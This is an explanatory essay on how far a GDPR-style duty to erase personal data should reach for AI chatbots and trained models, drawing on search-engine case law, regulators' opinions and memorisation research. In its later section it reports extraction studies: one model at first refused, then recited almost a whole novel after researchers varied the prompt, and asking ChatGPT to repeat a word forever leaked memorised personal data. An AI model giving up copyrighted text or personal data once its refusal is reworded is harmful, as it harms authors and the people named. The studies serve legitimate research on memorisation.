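# How far a legal duty to erase information from a trained AI model should reach

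## Erasure rights, search engines and trained models

The right to erasure, often called the right to be forgotten, lets a person require an organisation to delete information about them. Its best-known legal form is Article 17 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Courts and regulators worked out much of what the right means in disputes over search engines. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer many of the questions about people that once went to a search engine, but they hold information in a very different form.

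When an erasure request succeeds, someone must still decide how much the organisation has to erase. The reach of the duty is which parts of a system it covers, and which places, languages, wordings, inferences and copies.

### Article 17 and its exceptions

Under the GDPR, personal data is any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person, called the data subject. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process that data. The data subject sends an erasure request to the controller, which owes any duty to erase.

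Article 17(1) gives a person the right to have data erased only if at least one of six grounds applies. The controller may no longer need the data for the purpose for which it collected them. The data subject may have withdrawn consent, leaving the processing without a legal basis. The data subject may object to the processing, and the controller must then erase the data unless it has overriding legitimate grounds to continue (for direct marketing, the objection alone is enough). The remaining grounds are that the controller processed the data unlawfully, that EU or national law obliges it to erase them, and that it collected them when offering an online service to a child.

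Consent hardly matters for text that a company has gathered from the web, because the company never asked the people named in it. Requests to erase such text usually depend on whether the processing is still necessary, or on the person's objection to it.

Article 17(3) lists five exceptions. A controller may keep processing data where this is necessary for freedom of expression and information, for a legal obligation or public task, for public health, for legal claims, or for archiving, research and statistics that erasure would seriously impair. National law can add more. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* cites further restrictions in section 60 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018. The exceptions apply only "to the extent that" the processing is necessary, so they may justify keeping a fact available in one way but not in another.

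The most important exception to erasure here is freedom of expression and information, which protects journalists' interest in publishing and readers' interest in finding out. A newspaper that keeps a truthful court report in its archive can rely on both interests. A company that only helps people find the report has a weaker claim to the interest in publishing, and a case about an old auction notice showed how much that matters.

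### Google Spain

In March 2010 Mario Costeja González complained to Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD. A Google search for his name returned two pages of the newspaper *La Vanguardia* from early 1998 announcing a property auction to recover social security debts. The proceedings had ended years before. He asked the agency to make the newspaper remove or alter the pages, and to make Google stop showing them.

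The agency rejected the complaint against the newspaper because the Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs had ordered the notice published to attract bidders. It upheld the complaint against Google. Google went to court, and the Spanish judges referred the questions of principle to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The CJEU answered them in *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), which interpreted the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive, and remains the starting point for later law in this area.

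The judges held that Google was a controller, because a search engine collects, stores and organises personal data and shows them to its users, and its operator decides why and how this is done. They rejected Google's argument that its software treats all web pages alike, without picking out personal data, and that it has no control over what other people publish. They also held that the search engine's activity is distinct from the publisher's and additional to it. A search on a name brings a page to people who would otherwise never have found it, and it gathers scattered pages into a "structured overview" from which anyone can build a profile of the person. The operator therefore owes a duty of its own, "within the framework of its responsibilities, powers and capabilities". That qualification caused little trouble for search engines, since removing a link is easy, but it is much harder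 to say what the operator of a trained model is capable of.

Google's fallback argument was that Costeja González should go to the publisher, who can judge whether the publication is lawful and has the least restrictive means of undoing it. The CJEU let him go straight to Google for several reasons. Other sites can easily copy a page, and some publishers are beyond the reach of EU law. A publisher may enjoy a legal privilege for journalism that a search engine does not appear to share. Publishing a page and listing it in search results also serve different interests and affect the person differently, so the weighing of interests can justify the text on the newspaper's site but not in the search results. The judges thought that a page's appearance in the results for a person's name could even intrude more on privacy than the original publication.

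As a rule, the data subject's rights outweigh both the operator's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the information by searching for the person's name, though the person's role in public life can reverse this. The data subject need not show harm. The information may be true and lawfully published, because processing that was lawful at first can become unlawful as the information loses its relevance. The auction notices were sixteen years old, and the judges saw no special public interest in them, but they left the Spanish court to confirm this.

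The remedy was narrower than the one the agency had chosen. The AEPD had ordered Google to withdraw the data from its index. The CJEU required the removal of links from the results of a search on the man's name, which is delisting. Removing a page from the index altogether, so that no search finds it, is de-indexing. After a delisting, the source page and the search engine's index and cache all still hold the data, as the EDPB's *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) explain. (The EDPB, or European Data Protection Board, brings together the national data protection authorities.)

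The GDPR later strengthened the data subject's position by requiring the controller to show compelling grounds, whereas the 1995 directive had required this of the person objecting. The EDPB accepts a refusal to delist only where the operator can demonstrate that the listing is strictly necessary for users' freedom of information. It names a minor criminal offence from long ago that still causes the person trouble as one of the circumstances that favour delisting.

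### How a model comes to make a statement about a person

In an invented example of that sort, prosecutors charged Elena Markova, a nurse in Lyon, with theft in 2013 and later dropped the charge. French newspapers reported the case. Her name also appears in Cyrillic, as Елена Маркова, and other people have the same name. Years later someone asks a chatbot who she is, and the answer mentions the theft.

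Developers train language models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web. In *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), which compares language models with search engines, Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model. Web pages from the Common Crawl archive supplied 60% of its training data. Such a collection can easily include the newspaper reports about Markova, reposts of them, and pages about other people with her name.

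Training then uses the text to set the model's weights. A language model is essentially a very large formula, and the weights are its billions of adjustable numbers. Given some text, the formula produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training shifts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that maximize the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ) over the tokens xₜ of the training text. An article about Markova changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and the next article, on football or tax law, changes the same weights again. After training, the model runs without the articles.

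The software writes an answer one word at a time, drawing each word at random according to probabilities the model supplies. Suppose the text so far reads "In 2013 prosecutors in Lyon charged Elena Markova with". The model might give "theft" a probability of 0.6 and "fraud" 0.1, and spread the rest over other words. Most draws would give the true charge, but one in ten would give an accusation that no newspaper printed, in an equally confident sentence. The same question can therefore produce different answers. In April 2024, Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT identical prompts about a dead professor of medicinal chemistry and got two different accounts, both wrong, with errors about the professor's authorship and date of death.

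Many chatbots also use retrieval. Before the model answers, software runs a search and adds the pages it finds, such as the newspaper report, to the model's input. This part of the system works much like a search engine, so the remedy from *Google Spain* can be applied to it with little change. The operator can stop fetching the report when a user asks about Markova by name. But this doesn't change the model's weights, and the model may still produce the charge from them. Changing the weights alone would not be enough either if the software kept fetching the report.

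Zhang and colleagues conclude that organisations that train such models should count as controllers. Like search engines, chatbots make scattered information about a person widely available, and their providers do not share the interests of the original publishers. The argument is persuasive for a company whose chatbot answers questions about named people. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the EDPB could describe search engine providers as companies that do not produce information, while a chatbot composes new sentences, some of them false.

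### Why there is no entry to delete

A search index works roughly like the index of a book. For each term, it lists the addresses of the pages where the term occurs. Zhang and colleagues point out that either the publisher or the search operator can start the erasure. If the publisher takes the page down, the search entry lapses once the stored copy expires. The operator can also suppress the link while the page stays up.

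Neither method works on a model's weights. Deleting the newspaper reports from the training collection helps only with the next model, because the current one has already learned from them. The weights also have no row headed "Markova" that an engineer could delete. The numbers that make "theft" probable after her name also affect the model's text about other nurses, other thefts and unrelated subjects. Retraining the model without the reports would avoid this problem, but it would be slow. Zhang and colleagues note that Meta trained its first LLaMA model between December 2022 and February 2023, while a controller generally has about a month to carry out an erasure. Researchers have developed faster methods, known as machine unlearning, which try to make a trained model behave as if it had not learned particular data.

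Markova would also have trouble finding out what there is to erase. Costeja González could search for his name and read the list of results. A chatbot's answers can vary, so if one leaves out the theft charge, the next may still include it. Prompting cannot produce a complete list of what the weights hold, and developers often keep their training data secret.

The information may still be recoverable. Models can memorise particular training content, which means that they can reproduce it exactly or nearly so, and Zhang and colleagues found that personal data can surface even when the user has not asked for them. The weights can thus yield a fact about Markova although nobody can point to where it is. The law has dealt with things that are hard to delete before, but their location was usually known.

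In October 2026 the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position for amending the GDPR. Under this position, as Cornelißen (2026) describes it in *Daten-Omnibus*, a company that found sensitive data such as health information in its training material would have to delete the data. If that were technically impossible, it would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The amendment is not yet law, and the European Parliament has yet to settle its own position.

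### What Elena Markova's request leaves to decide

Whether Markova should win is a question one could argue about. She has no role in public life, the charge is old, and the prosecutors dropped it. Against that, a hospital might say that an accusation of theft bears on a nurse's work, particularly if the alleged victim was a patient. Assume that a regulator has weighed all this and that her request is justified. The company that runs the chatbot must now erase, and the regulator has to say how far:

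1. The link to her name. The company might only have to keep the charge out of answers to questions that name her, or it might also have to deal with a question about Lyon nurses accused of theft in 2013.
2. The place in the system. The duty might stop at retrieval and the finished answer, or extend to the training collection and the weights. That depends partly on whether the weights contain personal data in the legal sense, and partly on what retraining, unlearning and filtering can achieve.
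3. Territory. The erasure might apply to users in France, in the whole EU or everywhere, a choice that the EU's judges faced for search engines in *Google v CNIL* in 2019.
4. Language. A question in Russian, or one that gives her name in Cyrillic or in another spelling, might bring the charge back, while a crude block on the name would affect everyone who shares it.
5. Wording. An answer can convey the accusation without the word "theft" and without a single sentence from the newspapers.
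6. Inference. A model might supply details from which a reader works out the charge, or add a conviction that never happened.
7. Copies. The company may have trained a successor on the same text, and other people may have downloaded the weights and built models of their own.
8. Proof. Markova and the regulator need some way of telling whether the company has done what it had to do.

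## What delisting removes: the link between a name and a fact

A search operator can grant an erasure request by delisting a page or by taking a weaker or stronger measure. Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, compared these options in his office's *Investigation and recommendations concerning Google search engine service's compliance with its obligations* (2025), where he decided a complaint much like Elena Markova's.

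### Lower ranking, delisting and de-indexing

Police had arrested the complainant many years earlier over an allegation of having sex without disclosing an HIV infection. The prosecutor halted the case soon afterwards because the public health authority was satisfied that the complainant posed no current risk. Most of the news articles about the charge never mentioned this, and several of the articles appeared at the top of Google's results for the complainant's name. The complainant described a landlord who invited them back to see an apartment, then punched them and sent them down a flight of stairs while yelling about rapists. A coworker later tried to get them fired.

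Canada's privacy statute for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), has no equivalent of Article 17, but it limits companies to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. In Dufresne's view, a search engine breaks this rule when returning a page for someone's name causes significant harm that outweighs the public interest in finding the page that way.

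The mildest remedy Dufresne considered was to rank the articles lower, as Google has done with websites that publish mugshots and charge people to remove them. But the articles would still have come up on a later page in a search for the name, and he thought this could do serious harm. De-indexing would also have hidden them from people interested in how Canada prosecutes HIV non-disclosure. He wanted those people to be able to find the articles, so he chose delisting.

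So he weighed the value of being able to find the articles by name, which can be small even when the articles themselves are valuable. He used seven factors, drawn partly from European, British and Quebec practice.

| Factor | Finding in this case |
|---|---|
| Whether the person is a public figure | Not a public figure |
| Working life or private life | Private life |
| Adult or minor | Adult, which slightly favours keeping the results |
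| Outcome of any criminal charge | Stayed early by the prosecutor; a conviction, or a stay caused by court delays, would have raised the public interest |
| Accuracy and currency | Most articles omit the stay |
| Whether a current public debate needs the link to this person | No, because the debate is about the law in general |
| Time since publication | Many years |

Most of these factors would favour Markova too, though working life is doubtful in her case.

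The recommendation covered searches for all or part of the complainant's name, but only for the articles in the complaint. If other pages about the charge turned up, the complainant would have to ask again, though Dufresne strongly encouraged Google to consider such requests. Delisting therefore removes specific pages from the results for a specific name. A model's weights contain no pages, so the nearest thing its operator can suppress is the fact itself, here the theft charge, in connection with Markova's name. That duty is broader than delisting because it covers every article that reported the charge, including any that Markova has never seen.

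Google refused to delist the articles. It wants the courts to decide first whether PIPEDA contains a right to delisting, when that right applies, and whether it violates freedom of expression under section 2(b) of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. One news organisation told Commissioner Dufresne that delisting would make search results look unreliable and incomplete. Dufresne replied that search results are not an archive, because Google orders them by its own measure of relevance, businesses configure their sites to rank higher, and Google already removes or demotes some lawful pages.

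The Commissioner cannot issue binding orders. In August 2026, as the one-year time limit for going to court ran out, his office asked the Federal Court to enforce the recommendation (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Notice of application filed with Federal Court*, 2026). The Canadian Press reported that the application also covers AI Mode, the Google feature that answers a search with composed text. The office asks that Google "remove, if necessary, all related Google Artificial Intelligence Mode text" containing the disputed search results. This would extend delisting to a language model only in part, because the request is tied to the listed articles and so seems not to cover what a model might write about the complainant from its weights alone.

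The case is still pending, and the statute it concerns may change. The law firm Gowling WLG reports that a government bill, C-36, would repeal PIPEDA's privacy provisions and make a new commissioner responsible for regulating businesses.

### Sensitive data, criminal charges and false claims

European law treats information like the Canadian complainant's more strictly. The GDPR prohibits processing data about health, sex life, religion or political opinions, with exceptions, and restricts processing data about criminal offences. A search engine that indexes the whole web cannot check every page for such data in advance. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this problem in its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2019) in *GC and Others*.

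Four people had asked Google to delist pages about them. One was a former election candidate targeted by a satirical video montage about an alleged affair with a mayor. Another had been a public relations officer for the Church of Scientology. A third had been investigated over the funding of a political party. A court order had cleared him in 2010, but most of the articles dated from the start of the investigation and did not mention the order. The fourth was serving or had served a seven-year sentence for sexual assaults on children. Google refused all four requests, and the French data protection authority, the CNIL, closed their complaints.

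The judges held that the rules on sensitive data apply to search engines, but only because of the links they show after a search for a person's name, and only once that person asks. The operator may then keep such a link only if it is strictly necessary for users' freedom of information. Data about offences include reports of an investigation or trial, even if the offence was never proved, so Markova's dropped charge counts. If a report describes an earlier stage of a case and no longer matches the person's situation, the operator must consider factors such as the seriousness of the offence, the outcome, the time since and the consequences for the person.

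The CJEU added a fallback for people whose delisting requests fail. Even if the operator may keep the links, it must reorder the results to give a correct picture of the current legal position, with pages about the outcome of the case first. This duty is easy to adapt to a chatbot. If the operator may keep mentioning the charge against Markova, the chatbot's answer can say in the same sentence that prosecutors dropped it.

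Markova does not dispute that prosecutors charged her, but other people say the reports about them are false, and then someone has to prove it. Two managers of an investment group asked Google to delist articles that criticised the group's business model, and to remove thumbnail photos of themselves from its image search. Google answered that it did not know whether the articles were accurate. The CJEU divided the burden of proof in *TU and RE v Google*, which it summarised in *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022).

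The person must show that the information, or a significant part of it, is manifestly inaccurate, using evidence they can reasonably be expected to find. They need not sue the publisher first. The operator must assess this evidence but need not look for more. If the falsehood isn't obvious, the operator may refuse, and the person can turn to a regulator or a court. Once the operator learns of such proceedings, it must warn users about them. If the person does prove the inaccuracy, the operator must delist the result, because the judges held that nobody has a right to spread or receive false information of this kind. A barrister notes in Panopticon's *Erasure requests* (2022) that this works only for statements of fact, since nobody can prove a value judgment true or false.

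Dufresne took a narrower view of accuracy under Canadian law, in which Google's snippets must match the pages they link to, but Google is not responsible for whether those pages are true. Both the European and the Canadian rule assume that each result links to a publisher's page. When a chatbot answers from its weights, there is no such page, so the operator can hardly argue that it only pointed to someone else's claim.

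The thumbnails in *TU and RE* resemble a chatbot's answers more closely. They appear in the results without the article that explains them, so the CJEU required the operator to weigh their value separately, taking account only of any text shown directly with them. A chatbot's sentence about a theft charge also appears without the original article, so it would be consistent to judge that sentence on its own, even if the newspaper report should stay online.

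### Applying the rule to a chatbot

Suppose the regulator gives Markova the equivalent of a delisting. The chatbot must leave out the theft charge when a question names her, but may still discuss hospital thefts. If someone asked "Who is Elena Markova, the nurse in Lyon?", it would answer without mentioning the charge. It would still answer "Do French prosecutors often drop theft charges against hospital staff?" in full, and might draw on reports of her case to do so. So far, this works as delisting does in search.

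A direct question, such as "Has Elena Markova ever faced a criminal charge?", is harder to handle. A search engine shows a shorter list of results, and few users will notice, but a chatbot has to write something. "No" would be false, and a refusal would reveal the charge if the chatbot refused only when there was one to hide. The operator could adopt a standard reply, that the chatbot does not discuss criminal charges against private individuals. But the reply only protects Markova if the chatbot also gives it about people who have never faced a charge, and about people whose convictions the public has good reason to know of. Users therefore lose more information than they do from a single delisting.

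Whether a question names someone is also less clear in a conversation than in a one-line search query. A chatbot user might paste in Markova's CV and ask, "Is there anything in this applicant's past that I should worry about?" Her name appears only in the CV. A rule that covered only the latest message would be of little use to her, so the rule has to cover everything in the model's input, including documents and earlier messages.

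### People who share a name

Delisting hardly affects other people called Elena Markova. If Google removes reports of the theft charge from searches for the name, people looking for a dentist called Elena Markova lose only pages that were never about her. If a chatbot operator simply blocked the name, the chatbot would also stop answering questions that name the dentist.

ChatGPT did something like this in late 2024. Users noticed that it broke off with an error message instead of writing the name "David Mayer". They soon found other names with the same effect, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a hard-coded filter stopped the model's output before it reached the user, whatever the context. The software developer Willison (2024)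 pointed out that only the consumer apps were affected. OpenAI's API, which gives other companies' software access to the same models, produced the names normally, so the names had been blocked without changing the models' weights.

ChatGPT had invented lurid claims about one of the people named, an Australian mayor called Hood. Willison notes that Hood settled with OpenAI out of court. Other names were harder to explain. Turley, a law professor, told 404 Media that he had not sued OpenAI and that nobody there had contacted him.

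OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake and soon lifted that block, but the other names stayed blocked for the time being. According to another report in the AI Incident Database, a spokesman said ChatGPT may sometimes withhold certain information about people to protect their privacy. OpenAI's European privacy policy at the time let people have their personal data deleted from its products, but the company would not say whether such a request had led to the Mayer block.

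The filter erased far too much. Hood had objected to false claims about himself, but the filter also removed true statements about him and statements about every other Brian Hood. It would have interrupted a user asking for a summary of a document that mentioned one of them. Entrepreneur reported a warning from the technology site Ars Technica that attackers could use the blocked names to interfere with the chatbot. The error messages also brought press attention to people who may have wanted less of it.

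After the fix, ChatGPT answered questions about David Mayer by saying the name was fairly common and asking which one the user meant. This suggests that the duty would handle namesakes better if it applied to a person instead of a string of letters. The chatbot would leave out the theft charge if the user meant the nurse in Lyon, and answer as usual if the user meant the dentist. If the user didn't say, it should still leave out the charge, since mentioning it would cast suspicion on every Elena Markova. But the operator would have to keep a record of who the nurse is and what the chatbot must not reveal about her. This takes more information than blocking her name, and the record would be damaging if it leaked.

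### Questions that describe a person without naming them

A user might also ask the chatbot, "Which nurse in Lyon did prosecutors charge with theft in 2013?" Delisting does not affect the equivalent search, so someone who types "nurse Lyon theft 2013" into Google may still find the newspaper reports and read Markova's name there. If the regulator copied the search rule exactly, the chatbot could lawfully answer "Elena Markova".

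There is a good legal argument that a name-only rule is too weak. The GDPR protects anyone who is identifiable, with or without a name, and Article 17 does not mention searches by name. That restriction comes from cases about search engines. In *GC and Others* the CJEU held the operator responsible for displaying a link in the results for a person's name, because this can seriously affect the person. A chatbot that replies "Elena Markova" itself links her name to the charge. A search by description also leaves the user with a list of pages to read, while a chatbot may connect a hospital, a town and a year and give the name in one sentence. A name-only rule is also easy to get around, because an employer checking on Markova can describe her instead.

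However, the people who harmed the Canadian complainant had already met them. A landlord or coworker usually searches by name, so a rule that covers only name searches stops most of these searches. People who search for a description of a crime are more likely to be interested in the crime, and may well be journalists or researchers.

Freedom of expression matters most here. According to the Centre for Free Expression's *The “right to be forgotten” arrives in Canada* (2026), it would be fairly easy to show that even ordinary delisting infringes section 2(b), which protects listeners as well as speakers. The dispute would then be over whether the infringement is justified, which depends on whether the measure restricts expression as little as possible and whether its benefits outweigh its harms. Dufresne judged the effect on expression minimal partly because people could still find the articles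 with other search terms. That reason would no longer apply if an erasure duty covered those other terms too. In *GC and Others*, the CJEU also took account of the public's interest in researching past events, including old criminal cases.

There is also no clear line between descriptions that identify Markova and those that don't. "A nurse in Lyon" fits thousands of people, "a nurse in Lyon charged with theft" fits perhaps a handful, and one more detail may leave only her. A filter that had to catch every description leading to her would suppress a lot of harmless information about hospitals and theft.

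Most of this objection is about losing access to the events, though, and the operator can keep those available. If a user asks which nurse prosecutors charged in 2013, the chatbot could answer that they charged one and later dropped the case, without naming her. Dufresne's reasoning supports this, since he found that the complainant's name added nothing meaningful to the debate about the law. Under such a rule, no answer would connect Markova's name with the charge, whether the user asked about her or about the charge. This would hinder a journalist investigating how a particular hospital vets its staff, for whom the name matters, but a search by subject would still find the newspaper reports online. A colleague who knew part of the story might recognise Markova even in an answer without her name. To prevent that, the operator would have to suppress the event itself, and neither Dufresne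 nor the CJEU has asked a search engine to go that far.

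## Whether a trained model itself contains personal data

A company can stop its chatbot from linking Markova to the theft charge in any answer without changing the model's weights. She can also demand a change to the weights only if they contain personal data, because the GDPR covers nothing else. If they don't, her right to erasure covers only the training files and the chatbot's answers. If they contain the charge, the company processes her data just by storing the model, and again each time it shares a copy.

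European regulators took different views in 2024 on whether a trained model contains personal data. Judges in London and Munich have since reached opposite results on a similar question in copyright law, whether a model contains copies of the works in its training data.

### The argument that the weights contain no personal data

The data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg made the argument in *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a July 2024 discussion paper. It starts from how a model handles text. Software cuts the text into tokens, so "Markova" might become "Mark" and "ova", and training leaves only weights that capture how tokens relate to one another across all the training text. The fragment "ova" carries no information about a nurse in Lyon. The authority contrasted this with identifiers that the CJEU has accepted as personal data, such as IP addresses, which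 can each lead to a particular person.

The authority knew that researchers had made models output personal data, but it argued that this does not prove the models stored the data, because a model can produce a true statement about someone by coincidence. It also doubted that deliberate attacks on a model are legally relevant, because information is personal data only if someone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. In its view, that excludes means requiring disproportionate effort.

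On this view, Markova can request erasure for the chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model. The company must still follow the GDPR when it trains a model on personal data, but a breach during training does not make the finished model unlawful to use.

A practical argument also supports this position. If the weights are personal data, every company that runs a copy of a model may owe duties to millions of people it cannot list. Most of the harm to those people comes from other people seeing a chatbot's output about them, and the GDPR applies to that output anyway.

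But the point about tokens would also exclude files that do hold personal data. A word processor stores "Markova" as numbers, and a compressed file contains no readable sentence about her, yet both hold personal data because a program can restore the text. Whether a model holds personal data depends on whether someone can get the information back out of the weights, and with how much effort. That is a factual question, and the answer may differ between models and between people.

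The English High Court took a similar view of weights in *Getty Images v Stability AI* in November 2025. Getty, a picture agency, complained that Stability AI had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's photographs. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that any training took place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

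Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but only if it had at some point contained a copy of a protected work, which the weights of Stable Diffusion never had. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), which compares the ruling with German case law, explains that she distinguished learned parameters from stored reproductions. Getty had argued that making the model would have infringed copyright if Stability had done so in the United Kingdom, not that the weights stored its photographs. The judge therefore did not have to decide what would follow if a claimant proved that a model had memorised a particular picture. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

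### Measuring memorisation

Computer scientists usually test for memorisation by giving a model the start of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues with the rest. In a common version, the model gets 50 tokens and must produce the next 50 exactly. The probability q that it succeeds in one attempt is the product of fifty probabilities:

q = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token after all the tokens before it. If every p is 0.99, q is about 0.6, and the passage appears in most attempts. If every p is 0.9, q falls to about 0.005. Repeating the prompt n times gives a 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ chance of seeing the passage at least once, so with q at 0.005 it takes about 450 attempts to reach a 90% chance. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes et al., 2024) proposed defining memorisation by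 the number of attempts allowed and the chance of success required, so that any claim that a model has memorised something includes the effort needed to extract it.

Anyone who has the weights can calculate q without generating any text. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues did this in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) for overlapping passages across whole books, using models whose weights are free to download. For 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of reproducing a 50-token excerpt. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the share was 0.13%.

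In Kadrey v. Meta, an American copyright case, the judge found that Meta's Llama models reproduced very little of the plaintiffs' books even under adversarial prompts, as Taylor Wessing notes. That fits the later measurements, which show that a model can hold nearly half of one novel and almost nothing of another. Whether "the model" contains its training data is therefore too general a question for a court to ask.

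*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested how well commercial chatbots' safeguards prevent them from reciting training data. The researchers gave each model the opening of a book, repeatedly asked it to continue, and measured how much of the book came back in long, nearly exact blocks. For the first Harry Potter novel, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 76.8% and xAI's Grok 3 returned 70.3%, without any attempt to get around their safeguards. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned 95.8% after the researchers varied the wording of the first prompt until it complied. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 needed far more of these attempts and then refused to continue after 4%. All four models are now old, and the results do not show how current ones behave. But a refusal is poor evidence that a model's weights do not contain a text, since Claude refused at first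 and then returned almost the whole book.

Models memorise repeated text much more readily than rare text. The web contains a great many copies and quotations of the Harry Potter novel, while Elena Markova's charge appeared only in a few newspapers and some reposts. But models can reproduce rare material too. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it output text from its training data. Of the outputs they checked, 16.9% contained memorised personal information such as email addresses and phone numbers.

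Developers often object that a model is far too small to contain its training data, which is true of the data as a whole. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) reports that small models, with at most about 20 million weights, could store about 3.6 bits per weight when trained on random strings, which have no patterns to learn. If the same rate holds for much larger models, one with 8 billion weights could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. That is only about 0.002 bits per token if the model learned from 15 trillion tokens, as some models of that size have, but it is enough to store a great many sentences about particular people.

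None of these tests quite fits Markova's complaint, which is that the model connects her with a theft charge in whatever words, not that it can recite fifty tokens of a newspaper report. A high probability for the word "theft" does not by itself show such a connection. Suppose the model gives "theft" a probability of 0.6 after "In 2013 prosecutors in Lyon charged Elena Markova with". If it gives 0.55 after the same words with an invented name, it has mostly learned that prosecutors often charge people with theft. If it gives only 0.1 with the invented name, it has probably learned something about her. Testers can therefore answer Hamburg's point about coincidence by comparing her name with names that never appeared in such reports.

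### The EDPB's two-part test

In September 2024 Ireland's data protection authority asked for a common European position because the national authorities had none. The EDPB responded that December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that authorities must decide case by case whether one is. The French authority's guidance on requests about models starts from the same position.

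A model automatically counts as containing personal data if its developer designed it to provide personal data from its training data. The EDPB's examples are a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to mimic it, and any model "designed to reply with personal data from the training" when a user asks about a specific person. A company could argue that it designed its chatbot to answer questions in general, and that people are only one subject among many. A regulator might reply that the company intends the chatbot to answer questions about politicians and actors, and tests whether it does. The EDPB did not say which of them would be right.

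For other models, the board's starting point is that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights. The original text may be gone, but the information can survive in mathematical form and come out again. The authority may accept that such a model is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

1. that someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, with little or no use of the chat interface;
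2. that someone obtains such data by asking the model questions, on purpose or by accident.

Both likelihoods must be "insignificant" for any data subject, taking into account all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Time, cost, available technology and access to the model all count. An unknown number of people can query a public model using unknown methods, while only employees can query an internal one. The same weights might therefore be anonymous if only a hospital's staff can use them, but not if they are available to the public online.

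Hamburg and the EDPB thus apply the same legal standard and disagree mainly about how hard it is to extract personal data from a model. The extraction studies support the EDPB's view. Some of the methods are laborious, but typing a question into a chatbot is a means that hundreds of millions of people use, and it clearly does not take disproportionate effort.

The first part of the test also matters for output filters. The EDPB notes that measures applied to a model's outputs may make it harder to obtain personal data by questioning the model, but may do nothing to stop someone with direct access to it. A company could therefore block every answer about Markova's charge and still hold her personal data in the weights.

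The company has to supply the evidence that its model is anonymous. The EDPB expects the company to document how it chose and cleaned its training data and how it tested the model against known attacks. These attacks include membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text was in the training data. Passing such tests shows only that the model resists the attacks the company tried. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the company took effective steps to make the model anonymous, it may find that the company has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance.

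The board set no figure for "insignificant". Its test also does not fully answer Markova's question, because it classifies a model as a whole, and a model fails if it reveals personal data about anyone in the training data. A model might fail because it can recite a minister's biography, even though it learned nothing about a nurse in Lyon. The GDPR would then apply to the model, but the nurse would still need evidence about her own name to show that the model contains anything for her to have erased.

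California's Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's consumer privacy act to say that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", and it lists AI systems capable of outputting personal information as an example. This rules out the argument that the numbers in a model cannot be personal information because of their form. But the amendment would do little for Elena Markova if she lived in California. The act's right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person, and its definition of personal information excludes publicly available information, including much of what appears in the press. The amendment matters more to someone whose own conversations with a chatbot were used to train the next model.

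### Two judgments from Munich

German judges have gone furthest in treating a model's weights as a place where content is stored. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in reply to simple prompts. According to Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025), which relies on the court's press release, the Munich Regional Court held on 11 November 2025 that the models had memorised the lyrics, and that fixing them in the model was itself a reproduction under copyright law. The court found that the outputs also infringed copyright. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the judgment describes the token probabilities in the memorised text as "often close to 100%".

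The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in both the model and its outputs, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. An output filter alone would not fully comply with the order, because the lyrics would remain in the model.

OpenAI had relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rightholder has opted out. The judges accepted that the exception can cover training, but refused to extend it to a song that remains in the finished model, because the song no longer serves any analysis. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) stresses that the exception still covers training that does not lead to memorisation.

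The same court applied this reasoning to music on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs. The case concerned six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". According to Conventus Law, GEMA gave the generator only the lyrics, a title and a style, and repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times. Some of the resulting songs had the original melodies. Lyrics limit where the stresses in a tune can fall, but they fit any number of melodies, so the court concluded that the music must have come from the model. It accepted one matching output per composition as sufficient evidence.

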